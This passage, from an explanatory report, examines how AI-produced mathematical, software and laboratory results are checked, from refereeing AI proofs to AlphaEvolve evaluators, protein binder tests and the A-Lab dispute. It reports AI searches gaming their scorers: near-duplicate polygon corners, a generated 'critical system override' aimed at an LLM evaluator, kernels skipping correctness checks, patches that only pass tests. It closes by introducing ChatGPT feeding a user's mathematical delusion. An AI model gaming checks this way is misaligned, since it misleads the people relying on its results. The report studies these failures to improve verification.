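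In June the disagreements were milder. In their summaries, the editors mention differences between neighbouring grades, for instance over a solution that one referee found essentially flawless and another wanted slightly revised, but no solution that one referee would have passed and another failed. The hardest case was a ProofCouncil solution in tropical geometry that relied on a key "fact" missing from the papers it cited. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but after a long search for a proof they had only some ideas. They debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution, and the editors rejected it.

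Human refereeing is probably less reliable in general than this agreement suggests. The referees were specialists in exactly the right field, they had a known answer to compare with, and no solution was longer than 12 pages. They also sat in the same building and could ask one another to clarify points of mathematics, although the organisers told them to make up their own minds. A referee for a claimed solution to an open problem usually works alone and has no answer to compare with.

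OpenAI's October release gives some indication of how many errors remain without that kind of review. By 10 October, four days after the release, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal for research mathematics. Together with the three withdrawn proofs, these make up about 2% of the 722 manuscripts. That figure is a minimum because it includes only errors found in the first few days.

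Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's founders, told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the June batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Thirty referees worked for two days, which is 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half for each of the 39 solutions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solutions cost about $12 each to produce. By October, GPT-6 Astra's cost less than $4 each, but the refereeing again took 30 people two days.

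At a day and a half per manuscript, one person who could referee all of mathematics would need nearly 1,100 days, or about five working years, to check OpenAI's 722 papers. That estimate is surely too low, since the manuscript on the zeta function alone runs to 199 pages. Repairs would take more time. For one of the June solutions that needed major revisions, a referee estimated that an expert would spend between two days and a week rewriting it, even though its approach was correct.

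## Do tests, scoring programs and simulations identify real advances?

Experts need about a day and a half to referee one AI-written proof, but a computer can score some kinds of candidate solution in seconds. For example, it can time a program, or count the points in a geometric arrangement and measure the gaps between them. Checks this fast can be part of the search, so each score affects what the model tries next.

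### A search guided by scores

Google DeepMind built two well-known systems of this kind, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. In AlphaEvolve, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a simple starting program and an *evaluator*, a second program that returns a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks programs from its store, favoring those with good scores, and puts them into a prompt.
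2. A language model suggests changes to one of them.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores the result.
4. The new program goes into the store with its score.

Suppose the goal is a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, but no closed loop of three or four links. AlphaEvolve writes programs that build such networks, and an evaluator runs each program, checks its network for forbidden loops and counts the links. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain that changing programs works better than changing networks directly because many of the best networks have a short description as code. For most problems, they had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a good object instead of building one directly. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and can try millions of objects, so one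 slow call to the language model leads to many quick trials.

FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain grid with no three in a line. It changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines, needs only thousands of samples, and allows evaluations that take hours.

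Tao (2025), one of Georgiev's co-authors, notes in *math discovery at scale* that many "hallucinations" score badly and drop out, but a few odd suggestions help the search escape a dead end.

### One more sphere

The *kissing number* is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the spheres are circles, and the number is six. Nobody knows the number in 11 dimensions, so researchers look for arrangements with more spheres. According to DeepMind's announcement, quoted on Lean Zulip, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 spheres to 593.

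To check the claim, we can give every sphere a radius of 1, which puts the outer centers 2 from the middle sphere's center. Two outer spheres don't overlap if their centers are at least 2 apart, meaning the directions to them from the middle differ by at least 60°. Rounding could make this check unreliable, because the centers of two touching spheres are exactly 2 apart.

Whole-number coordinates avoid the problem. The argument applies to any 593 points with such coordinates, provided that none is at the origin and no two are closer together than the farthest point is from the origin. Any two of the points form a triangle with the origin, and the side between them is at least as long as each of the other sides. The angle at the origin is opposite that side, so it is the largest in the triangle and must be at least 60°. Moving each point along its own direction to distance 2 from the origin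 then gives a valid arrangement.

Checking all 175,528 pairs of points takes about two million multiplications. DeepMind put its results in a public online notebook, and anyone can repeat the check without knowing how AlphaEvolve found the points.

The result doesn't rule out an arrangement of 594 spheres. It is also a small advance over human work. According to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, the doctoral student Mikhail Ganzhinov had found the arrangement of 592 and set records in 10 and 14 dimensions that AlphaEvolve did not beat.

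AlphaEvolve's best-known result is just as easy to check. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. A reader can expand the formulas and compare them with the definition of the matrix product. However, Strassen's method works for more kinds of numbers, so the new method is an improvement only for matrices of complex numbers.

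### What a high score leaves open

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23, equaled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

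A search that finds no improvement is weak evidence that none exists. In one problem about sets of points, AlphaEvolve got stuck until the researchers told it that a construction of a certain smaller size was possible. It immediately began finding better constructions and eventually reached that size.

A score also covers only the cases the evaluator tries. *Kakeya sets* contain a line in every direction, and one problem is to find small ones in a space where coordinates are remainders after division by a prime p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a pattern that uses p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 of the p³ points whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The evaluator could test many primes but not all of them, so another AI system wrote a general proof and a third translated it into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for the third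 system, and Georgiev and colleagues checked it by hand.

The four-dimensional result also looked like a bigger improvement than it was. Tao says the team later found essentially the same construction in a paper by Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao. The evaluator could not detect this overlap because it had compared AlphaEvolve's score only with the record the team knew.

### Why a search finds faults in the score

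A candidate can score well by solving the problem or by exploiting an error in the evaluator. The search keeps both kinds, and errors are often easier to find than solutions.

An evaluator's error rate on ordinary wrong candidates is a poor guide to its error rate during a search. Suppose a fault in the evaluator gives a high score to one wrong candidate in a million. A test on 3,000 wrong candidates would almost certainly miss the fault, but a search that scores ten million would probably run into it several times. Once one of these wrong candidates gets a high score, the system puts it into later prompts and produces more like it.

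One of the problems Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve asked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many corners in almost the same place. If a cluster is 10⁻¹² wide, the distances from any other corner to its members differ by at most 10⁻¹², so an evaluator that ignores differences below 10⁻¹⁰ will treat them as equal. Georgiev and colleagues call this kind of exploit a "cheating phenomenon".

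An evaluator can also fail by checking a condition at only some points. A program meant to confirm that a function is never negative might check it only at whole numbers. The function −sin²(πx) would pass, because it is 0 at every whole number, even though it is negative everywhere else.

An evaluator that includes a language model has further weaknesses. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that questioned a cheaper model playing a character in a logic puzzle. A reader's comment under Tao's post quotes the program that got a perfect score. The program announced a "critical system override" and instructed the character to tell only the truth, which removed the need to solve the puzzle.

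The same thing happened with a commercial announcement. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which wrote faster programs for graphics chips. Some of the reported speed-ups turned out to come from a flaw in the evaluation that let programs avoid the check for correct results, so a program could run faster by skipping the work.

### Repairing the score

Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each rounded number with a lower and an upper limit. The evaluator then scores only the worst case within those limits. His team did something similar for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can turn the corner of an L-shaped corridor. AlphaEvolve specified the sofa's position only at certain times, so the sofa might cut through a wall between them. The evaluator therefore counted only the parts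 of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor at all times. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the optimal sofa with this evaluator and found new sofas for other versions of the problem, including a three-dimensional one.

Strict arithmetic can reject correct answers, though. No equilateral triangle in the plane has corners whose coordinates are all rational numbers, so an evaluator that accepts only rational numbers would reject them all. Interval arithmetic, which calculates lower and upper limits for each distance, can show that two distances differ, but overlapping limits don't show that they are equal.

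When the evaluator tries a program on examples, hidden tests help. These are examples that the developers keep out of the search and use only at the end. But a program that fails on one input in a thousand will still pass 100 random hidden tests about 90% of the time. Hidden tests also gradually become ordinary ones if developers look at the results and then run the search again.

A second evaluator, written by someone else, catches coding mistakes that the first can't detect, but it won't catch a misunderstanding that both programmers share. If both programmers treat distances that match to ten decimal places as equal, both evaluators will accept the clustered polygon.

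Measuring the fastest program again removes the effect of luck. Suppose a search times 1,000 programs that are all equally fast, and random variation changes each measurement by about 2%. The best of them will appear about 6.5% faster than the rest. On average, a new measurement of that program will show no advantage. But if a flaw in the timing code favors the program, repeating the measurement with the same timing code won't reveal the flaw, because the program will benefit from it again.

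These repairs take skilled work. Georgiev and colleagues took up to a few hours on average to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that led to valid solutions.

### Choosing problems that are easy to check

Researchers can also choose a method of checking first and then look for problems that suit it. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems, all but ten of them unsolved. Some require an object that nobody has found, such as three 10×10 Latin squares that fit together in a certain way. Others require an object that beats a published record. A short program can completely check the answers to both kinds.

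Most of the problems instead ask for an exact formula for a number that people can so far only approximate. The evaluator compares the formula with the known value, usually to 20 digits. One such number, from a calculation in physics, is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The two values agree to 140 digits.

Such agreement is strong evidence but not proof. The number e^(π√163) differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than one part in 10²⁹, but the two are not equal. Wang and colleagues therefore call a matching formula a high-confidence conjecture until someone proves it. They also give a derivation for the physics number.

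A more common problem is an answer that has the right value but contains no discovery. A program can approximate the original integral to 20 digits and return the result, which matches because it is the same calculation. HorizonMath forbids this, and a language model screens the answers for forbidden methods. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 10 problems. Another 50 of its answers matched the numbers but broke the rules, so counting every numerical match would have raised its score from 10 to 60. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the screening model may miss loopholes or reject valid answers.

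The best of the nine models, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, solved 13 problems. Seven were among the ten with known solutions. The other six answers were new, and specialists confirmed them. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved three of the same six. Stronger models have appeared since, but a higher score would still reflect success only on questions whose answers a short program can check.

### When a program passes its tests

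Programmers can rarely choose their problems this way. They rely on tests, which in Iyengar's data accepted many wrong programs even on short tasks. Errors in larger programs can survive years of testing. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs open-source software on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, a method called *fuzzing*. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 libraries in that project. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years.

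Tests can mislead in the same way when a model repairs software. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious security flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change what the program does. Few patches succeeded. Some added a fragile safeguard that passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place.

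*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should obey, such as not misusing memory, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A general tool can look for violations of the first kind. But a program that counts a vote twice may otherwise run normally, so a tool can't detect the error unless it has been given the rule.

*Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives an example of an error that doesn't cause a crash. The search pattern ".abb|b" means "any character followed by abb, or else a single b", so it should match all of "zabb", but an older version of a widely used library returned only "b". To find such errors, a tester needs an *oracle*, a source of right answers. The tester can write a slow, simple version of the program and compare the two on many inputs. matklad's fuzzer for the library found this bug and another one,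 though he concedes that he knew in advance what he was looking for. Writing an oracle is harder when nobody has fully specified the program's correct behavior.

### Finding bugs without an oracle

In December 2026 Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using a language model to find *logic bugs*, in which software breaks one of its own implicit rules:

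- In *fuzzing*, the model helps write checks, and a program tries many inputs against them.
- In *symbolic execution*, a program treats the input as an unknown, like x in algebra, and works out which values would break a rule.
- In *agentic code review*, the model reads the code, forms suspicions and tests them.
- In *informal correctness proofs*, the model tries to argue in prose that the code obeys its rules, and looks for bugs where the argument fails.

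The researchers took 21 known bugs from four programs, including the database SQLite, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before the repair. In half of the trials they also told it which rule the code broke. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the numbers of bugs found:

| Method | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
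| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |

The figure of 13 overstates what symbolic execution achieved, because the model found those bugs by reading the code and the symbolic engine confirmed only two of them. The two methods that consist mostly of reading and reasoning did best. Telling the model the rule nearly doubled the result for code review and more than doubled it for informal proofs, so much of the difficulty lies in working out what the program is supposed to do.

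The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per bug. An input succeeded if the repaired and unrepaired programs gave different results for it. This scoring requires a repaired program, which nobody has for an undiscovered bug. Pogorelec notes that the researchers assumed a successful input reflected correct reasoning. Luck probably explains little of the result, since fuzzing found almost nothing, but the scores don't measure how many of the model's other inputs were false alarms.

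Newer models found more bugs. Without the rule, code review found one with Claude Sonnet 4.5, five with Opus 4.5 and 15 with Mythos 5.2. Antipov (2026) cautions in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that the set is small and that newer models remember some of the old bugs. Memory can't explain everything, because the work also turned up 316 other bugs in older versions of the software. Some 189 of these were already known or repaired, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127 to the developers.

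The researchers also examined newer software, including a Linux verifier that inspects small programs before the core of the system runs them. The informal proofs exposed more than a hundred errors in the verifier. One dated from 2020 and let an ordinary user gain extra privileges. The verifier relied on the fact that a certain memory address is never zero, but applied it to a comparison of only 32 bits. Half of a 64-bit address can be zero when the whole is not, so the verifier approved programs that could read memory unsafely.

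### Simulations as stand-ins for the world

Novikov and colleagues limit AlphaEvolve to tasks that a program can grade, which excludes tasks that need manual experiments. A simulator can make such a task gradable by computing what an experiment would probably show. The *AI for Science* workshop at NeurIPS 2026 lists "imperfect simulators and surrogate verifiers" among its main subjects. A surrogate is usually a model trained to predict the results of a slower simulation or of real measurements.

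Developers *validate* a simulator by comparing its results with measurements, but a simulator that is accurate in the cases they measured may be inaccurate in others. For example, the school physics formula for the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth ignores how far it swings. When the pendulum swings out to 10° from the vertical, the true time is only 0.2% longer than the formula predicts. At 90° it is 18% longer, and at 170° it is more than twice as long. Someone who validated the formula only on small swings would not discover these larger errors.

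New designs tend to lie outside the validated range because they differ from those already measured. A search makes this problem worse by choosing the designs with the highest predictions. Suppose 1,000 designs are all equally good, and 900 of them resemble designs that people have measured. The simulator's errors are typically about 1 unit for these 900 and about 3 units for the 100 unfamiliar designs. The highest-scoring familiar design will then appear about 3 units better than it is, and the highest-scoring unfamiliar one about 7.5 units better. The search will almost always select an unfamiliar design, even though it is no better than the others.

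If a simulator is wrong about a design, running it again would give the same wrong prediction. A second simulator helps if it rests on different assumptions, but two simulators fitted to the same measurements may both be wrong about designs outside the range of those measurements. The developers could also have the simulator return "uncertain" for designs unlike any that people have measured, but it would then approve none of the real discoveries among them. To find out how large the simulator's errors are for such designs, someone has to build and measure some of them.

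## What does a laboratory experiment settle?

An experiment can show that a design works even if every simulator predicted it would fail. But the experiment directly produces only an instrument reading, such as a curve or a row of peaks. A person or program then has to interpret the reading, and a false result can arise at that step as easily as during the lab work.

### One protein from proposal to replication

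*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) gives an unusually complete record of such a test. Two of Anthropic's Claude models designed *binders*, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. People at the company picked 16 targets and wrote a 16,000-word guide to the work. Claude then chose where on each target the binders should attach, ran open-source design programs, and delivered a ranked list of 30 designs per target in each campaign.

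One target was RBX1, part of a human enzyme. The hypothesis for each design was that its chain of amino acids would fold into a shape that fits RBX1's surface. Anthropic submitted the designs to the laboratories in shuffled order, without saying which model had made them or how Claude had ranked them.

The company Adaptyv Bio made each protein, fixed it to a sensor and passed the target over it at five concentrations. The sensor registers material that sticks. Fitting the curves gives the *dissociation constant*, K, which is the concentration at which the target occupies half of the binding sites. At concentration c,

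share of sites occupied = c / (c + K)

The design that Claude Mythos Preview had ranked first had a K of 3.9 nanomolar (nM), so the target fills about 72% of the sites at 10 nM. On the same plate, Adaptyv also measured the winner of an open design competition for RBX1. Its K was 45 nM, so the target fills 18% of the sites at the same concentration.

The winner had measured 26 nM in the competition, so repeating the measurement changed the result by a factor of 1.8. Noise of that size is far too small to explain an elevenfold difference, but it is enough to explain why the best-ranked design from the other model, Claude Opus 4.8, looked slightly better than the winner when it measured 30 nM.

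A second company, Twist Bioscience, made the same designs in human cells and tested them in a different format, without seeing Adaptyv's data. It measured 8.4 nM for the top design. A protein that sticks to everything would also pass this test, so Twist passed an unrelated protein over the sensor as a negative control and detected no binding to the design.

A design for a Nipah virus protein shows how an experimenter can misread a measurement. Twist's curves for it passed the quality check on the fit, so a program that checked only the fits would have counted the design as a binder. But the signal rose and fell in rectangular steps, and the same steps appeared with the unrelated protein. A change in the optical properties of the liquid causes such steps even when nothing binds. Anthropic also examined the shapes of the curves and rejected the design.

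Some tests lacked a *positive control*, a known binder used to check that the target still works. The positive controls for one target, TrkA, failed to form, and Adaptyv's plate for another target had no controls. A third target clumped and stuck to the sensors, so Anthropic excluded all 120 designs for it.

On the remaining 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound. The two companies agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured, but because most designs fail, random verdicts in the same proportions would already have agreed about 62% of the time. Anthropic wrote its rule for combining the verdicts after both companies had reported, which gave it some room to favor its own model. The rule made little difference, though, since Adaptyv alone had counted 336 binders.

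With 1,320 candidates, even a small false-positive rate could account for many of the hits. None of the 90 designs for one target, a bacterial protein called MBP, counted as a binder, so by the 3/n rule the false-positive rate for that target was probably below 3.3%. If the same limit held for the other targets, fewer than a tenth of the 354 binders would be false positives.

Selective reporting would have distorted the result more. On the target TREM2, 72 of 90 designs bound. A company that published only this result would have reported a success rate of 80%, based entirely on genuine measurements. Shanehsazzadeh reports every design, including the failures.

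### What a hit rate depends on

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence of binding to five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders using reasoning and ordinary code. Specialized biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates to test. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 bound (10.9%). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, had reported 19%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

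Results differed widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 binders for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. More than half of the successes came from IL-17A, so a different set of five targets could have halved or doubled the average success rate.

Claude's designs did much better on two of the same targets, with 54 binders out of 90 for VEGF-A and 49 out of 90 for IL-7Rα. But Claude had specialized programs generate the shapes, while GPT-6.2 worked them out itself. The two tests therefore measured different skills and don't show that Claude is the better protein designer. Specialized models also contributed to OpenAI's 10.9% by discarding weak candidates. To find out how much they contributed, someone would have to test a random sample of the discarded designs.

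The success rate also depends on the starting point. When OpenAI's models rewrote the binding loops of six existing antibody fragments, 128 of 182 new versions bound (70%). In another test, on five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments still bound (66%). These projects began with proteins that already worked, so the chance of success was higher before the model changed anything.

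A binder is also only an early step toward a drug. As oaoage notes, tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. Nobody has tested Claude's binders for biological activity.

### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known dispute over an automated experiment is about the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

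The targets came from databases of crystals that computer calculations predict to be stable. Language models trained on published recipes proposed which powders to mix and how hot to bake them. Robots mixed and baked the powders, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. Software then identified the compounds in the product. If the target made up half of the product or less, the system tried another recipe.

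The atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced layers, which reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles and produce a pattern of peaks. To interpret the pattern, a chemist or a program proposes a structure, computes the peaks it would produce, and adjusts its details until the computed peaks match the data as well as possible, a process called *Rietveld refinement*. A good match shows that the proposed structure could be present, but another structure may match equally well.

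Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials at all. They went through 36 compounds that the paper classed as full successes, two of them made with human help, and found at least one of four problems in 35:

| Problem | Compounds affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The computed peaks fit the data very badly | 18 |
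| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the atomic order that sets the target apart from a known material | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Their analysis of Mg₃NiO₄ illustrates the most common problem. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel atoms each have their own regular positions, whereas in a well-known family of materials the same atoms are scattered at random over those positions. The regular arrangement would produce an extra peak at about 21°, and the A-Lab's data have no such peak.

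The size of the crystal's repeating unit provides another clue. It is 4.2140 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide, and random mixtures of the two fall roughly on a straight line between these values. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.2031, so

magnesium share = (4.2031 − 4.1718) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.74

This is close to the formula Mg₃NiO₄, in which three-quarters of the metal atoms are magnesium. The robots had combined the right ingredients in the right proportions, but the most likely product was still a mixture that chemists have studied for years.

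X-rays sometimes can't distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one. Tin atoms have 50 electrons and antimony atoms have 51, so exchanging them barely changes the X-ray pattern. The A-Lab reported an ordered compound of lead, tin and antimony whose peaks would be almost identical to those of a known disordered one. Leeman and colleagues argue that when the data fit both, a chemist should assume the known material.

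Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, responded to early criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he supplied more data and conceded that a human could analyze the patterns better than the laboratory's software.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. They say that they re-analyzed the patterns by hand and that reviewers checked this work. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they upheld 36 and called four inconclusive. They also say that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gives a success rate of 63%, or 36 of 57 targets.

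So the critics won the argument about novelty, but the one about identification is less clear-cut, partly because the two sides count successes differently. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, and it still lists Mg₃NiO₄ among the compounds made with human help. Leeman and colleagues say a disordered version is usually just the known material. They also had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, which they admit is worse than having the originals. But the corrected paper is again a team's assessment of its own work, though this time reviewers looked at the patterns.

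The A-Lab's errors came from how it judged novelty and analyzed samples, so better robots would not have prevented them. The team treated a target as new if a standard database of known crystals did not list it, but that database omits many known compounds, especially disordered ones. The software then looked for the target in each sample. Leeman and colleagues say that a claim of discovery also requires trying to explain the data with known materials, including leftover ingredients.

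### Ideas tested on cells

Biologists have also tested hypotheses from language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Google's AI co-scientist as a set of agents that generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. In one test, the system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukemia. Specialists picked five of them to try on leukemia cells, and three reduced the cells' survival. Since specialists chose the five, the result reflects their judgment as well as the system's. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, so three out of five means little without a comparison with drugs the specialists picked without the system.

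In another test, the experiment came before the prediction, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had found that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by taking tails from different viruses, but had not yet published the finding. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first among its hypotheses. However, it had been given an earlier paper by the same group that described these pieces of DNA using viral tails, so it had less to work out than it first appeared.

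FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, built a system called Robin that proposes experiments and analyzes the results, while people do the bench work. Robin looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do this. In cultured cells, the glaucoma drug ripasudil increased the clearing. This result supports the claim that the drug has this effect on cells, but it doesn't yet show that the drug would help a patient's sight.

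Robin then proposed measuring which genes became more active after treatment. One was ABCA1, which helps cells export fats. Its extra activity might cause the improved clearing or merely accompany it. Blocking the gene and treating the cells again would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Where the interpretation goes wrong

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, runs no experiments of its own. It takes a dataset and a question, then spends up to 12 hours analyzing the data, reading papers and writing a report. Its developers, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, had scientists check 102 statements from such reports in 2025:

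| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The figure for interpretations is imprecise because it comes from only about 19 statements. The overall accuracy of 79% still overstates the accuracy of a report's conclusions, which are mostly interpretations. A conclusion may also depend on several statements. If it depends on two analyses, one claim from the literature and one interpretation, and errors are independent, all four are right only about 35% of the time.

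An interpretation can be wrong even when the prediction it supports comes true. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" and gives examples from a simulated particle detector in ice that records flashes of light from electrons and muons. Eulig asked AI agents whether the arrival times of the light could be used to distinguish electrons from muons.

One sound method is to measure the share of photons, or light particles, that arrive within a billionth of a second of the first. At 10 meters, this share is 37% for muons and 17% for electrons, so muons produce the sharper initial flash.

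Three of the five agents that received no hints also measured the early light, but they defined "early" as the first 20 to 25% of each event's duration. By that measure, electrons had the higher figure, 92% against 69%. The agents had found a real difference between the particles at that distance, but they explained it by saying that electrons produce the sharper initial flash, which is backwards.

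The difference came from the number of photons. A typical electron event had 114 and a typical muon event 14. With more photons, one is more likely to arrive very late and stretch the event. Suppose nearly all the light arrives within 10 nanoseconds, but one photon arrives at 100. The first quarter of the event then lasts 25 nanoseconds and includes almost all the light. At 25 meters, both particles produced only about four photons per event, and the difference disappeared, with 51% for each.

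Eulig found four cases of a correct answer with a wrong mechanism in 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and three more in eight runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. In one of the Claude runs, Eulig had planted a false hint about the physics. The agent rejected the hint because the data contradicted it, but then defended its choice of measurement with claims that its own tables contradicted. The models are no longer current, one person classified all the runs, and the sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

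Eulig proposes a check that needs no knowledge of the right answer:

1. Identify the explanation that the agent gives for its result.
2. Derive from it a prediction for a neighboring condition that the agent did not use as support, such as a greater distance.
3. Find or collect data for that condition.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim before anyone accepts it.

One Gemini agent, for example, argued that light from electrons should always be more spread out in time than light from muons, but its own data showed the opposite at 20 and 25 meters. The check flagged four of the seven cases. Catching the other three, which used the misleading definition of "early", required recomputing the result with the sound measure, which is possible only if someone already knows that measure. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven is weak evidence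 of how many new cases they would catch. Passing doesn't prove an explanation either, because a wrong one can make correct predictions in every condition tried.

Binding alone is weak evidence that a protein design touches its target where predicted. Each of Claude's designs comes with a prediction of where it touches its target, and nobody has confirmed any of these predictions by determining a structure. Twist also tested many of the binders on the mouse version of the target. A design that touches only parts that are identical in mice and humans should bind both versions. Shanehsazzadeh found that only 36% of the designs predicted to do this bound the mouse protein, compared with 52% of designs whose predicted contact area differed between the species in five or more places. Changes elsewhere in the mouse protein could explain some of this, and the results varied greatly between targets.

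### Missed discoveries, cost and delay

An experiment may fail because of its procedure even if the idea is right. Only 30% of the 353 recipes the A-Lab tried produced their targets. People made two of the targets it had missed by regrinding the samples and heating them to higher temperatures, which the laboratory's program could not do. A chemist who gave up on each material after one failed recipe would have dismissed many that can be made.

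Adaptyv's test of Claude's proteins missed binders too. Adaptyv could not produce 61 of the designs and counted them as failures. Twist made some of these, and five bound. The combined analysis included 19 binders that Adaptyv's results did not, about 5% of the total. A whole campaign can also find no binders for reasons that have little to do with the target. None of Mythos Preview's 60 designs for TNFα bound, whereas 12 of the 90 from Opus 4.8 did.

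The sensitivity of the instrument also limits what an experiment can settle. OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 improve a recipe for making proteins outside living cells, testing it on a single protein. When they tried the recipe on twelve other proteins, a standard detection method showed only six, according to The Decoder. The other six may have been absent, or present in amounts too small to detect.

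Repeating failed tests would recover some of these losses, but tests are slow and cost money. Claude's campaigns took one or two days, with computing budgets of $10,000 for a single target and $50,000 for 14, but making and measuring the proteins still takes weeks, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out. The backlog is far larger for materials. Google DeepMind's GNoME system, which helped to supply the A-Lab's targets, predicted 2.2 million new crystals and rated 380,000 of them stable. Outside laboratories have made 736. One laboratory working at the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days would need about 310 years to attempt the 380,000.

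Laboratories therefore test only the candidates that look best on a computer, so they miss some discoveries. It was almost impossible to tell from the prediction scores that every design for MBP would fail, because the median score was close to that for VEGF-A, where most designs bound. Claude's rankings did help, since 49% of the first-ranked designs in the three main campaigns bound, compared with 28% of all the designs. But 36 of the 41 lists contained at least one binder, and the first-ranked design failed in 16 of those. A laboratory that tested only the first-ranked design on each list would have concluded that Claude had found nothing in those 16.

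## Why do people accept false discoveries from AI, and what corrects them?

Unless the final check is automated, a person decides whether to believe a result from an AI system. The model that produced the result can also write arguments for accepting it, which can persuade a person but not a proof checker or a sensor.

### The Brooks case

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter in Ontario, came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He had no history of mental illness. The New York Times analyzed his conversations with ChatGPT in an article that DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. In 300 hours over 21 days, Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

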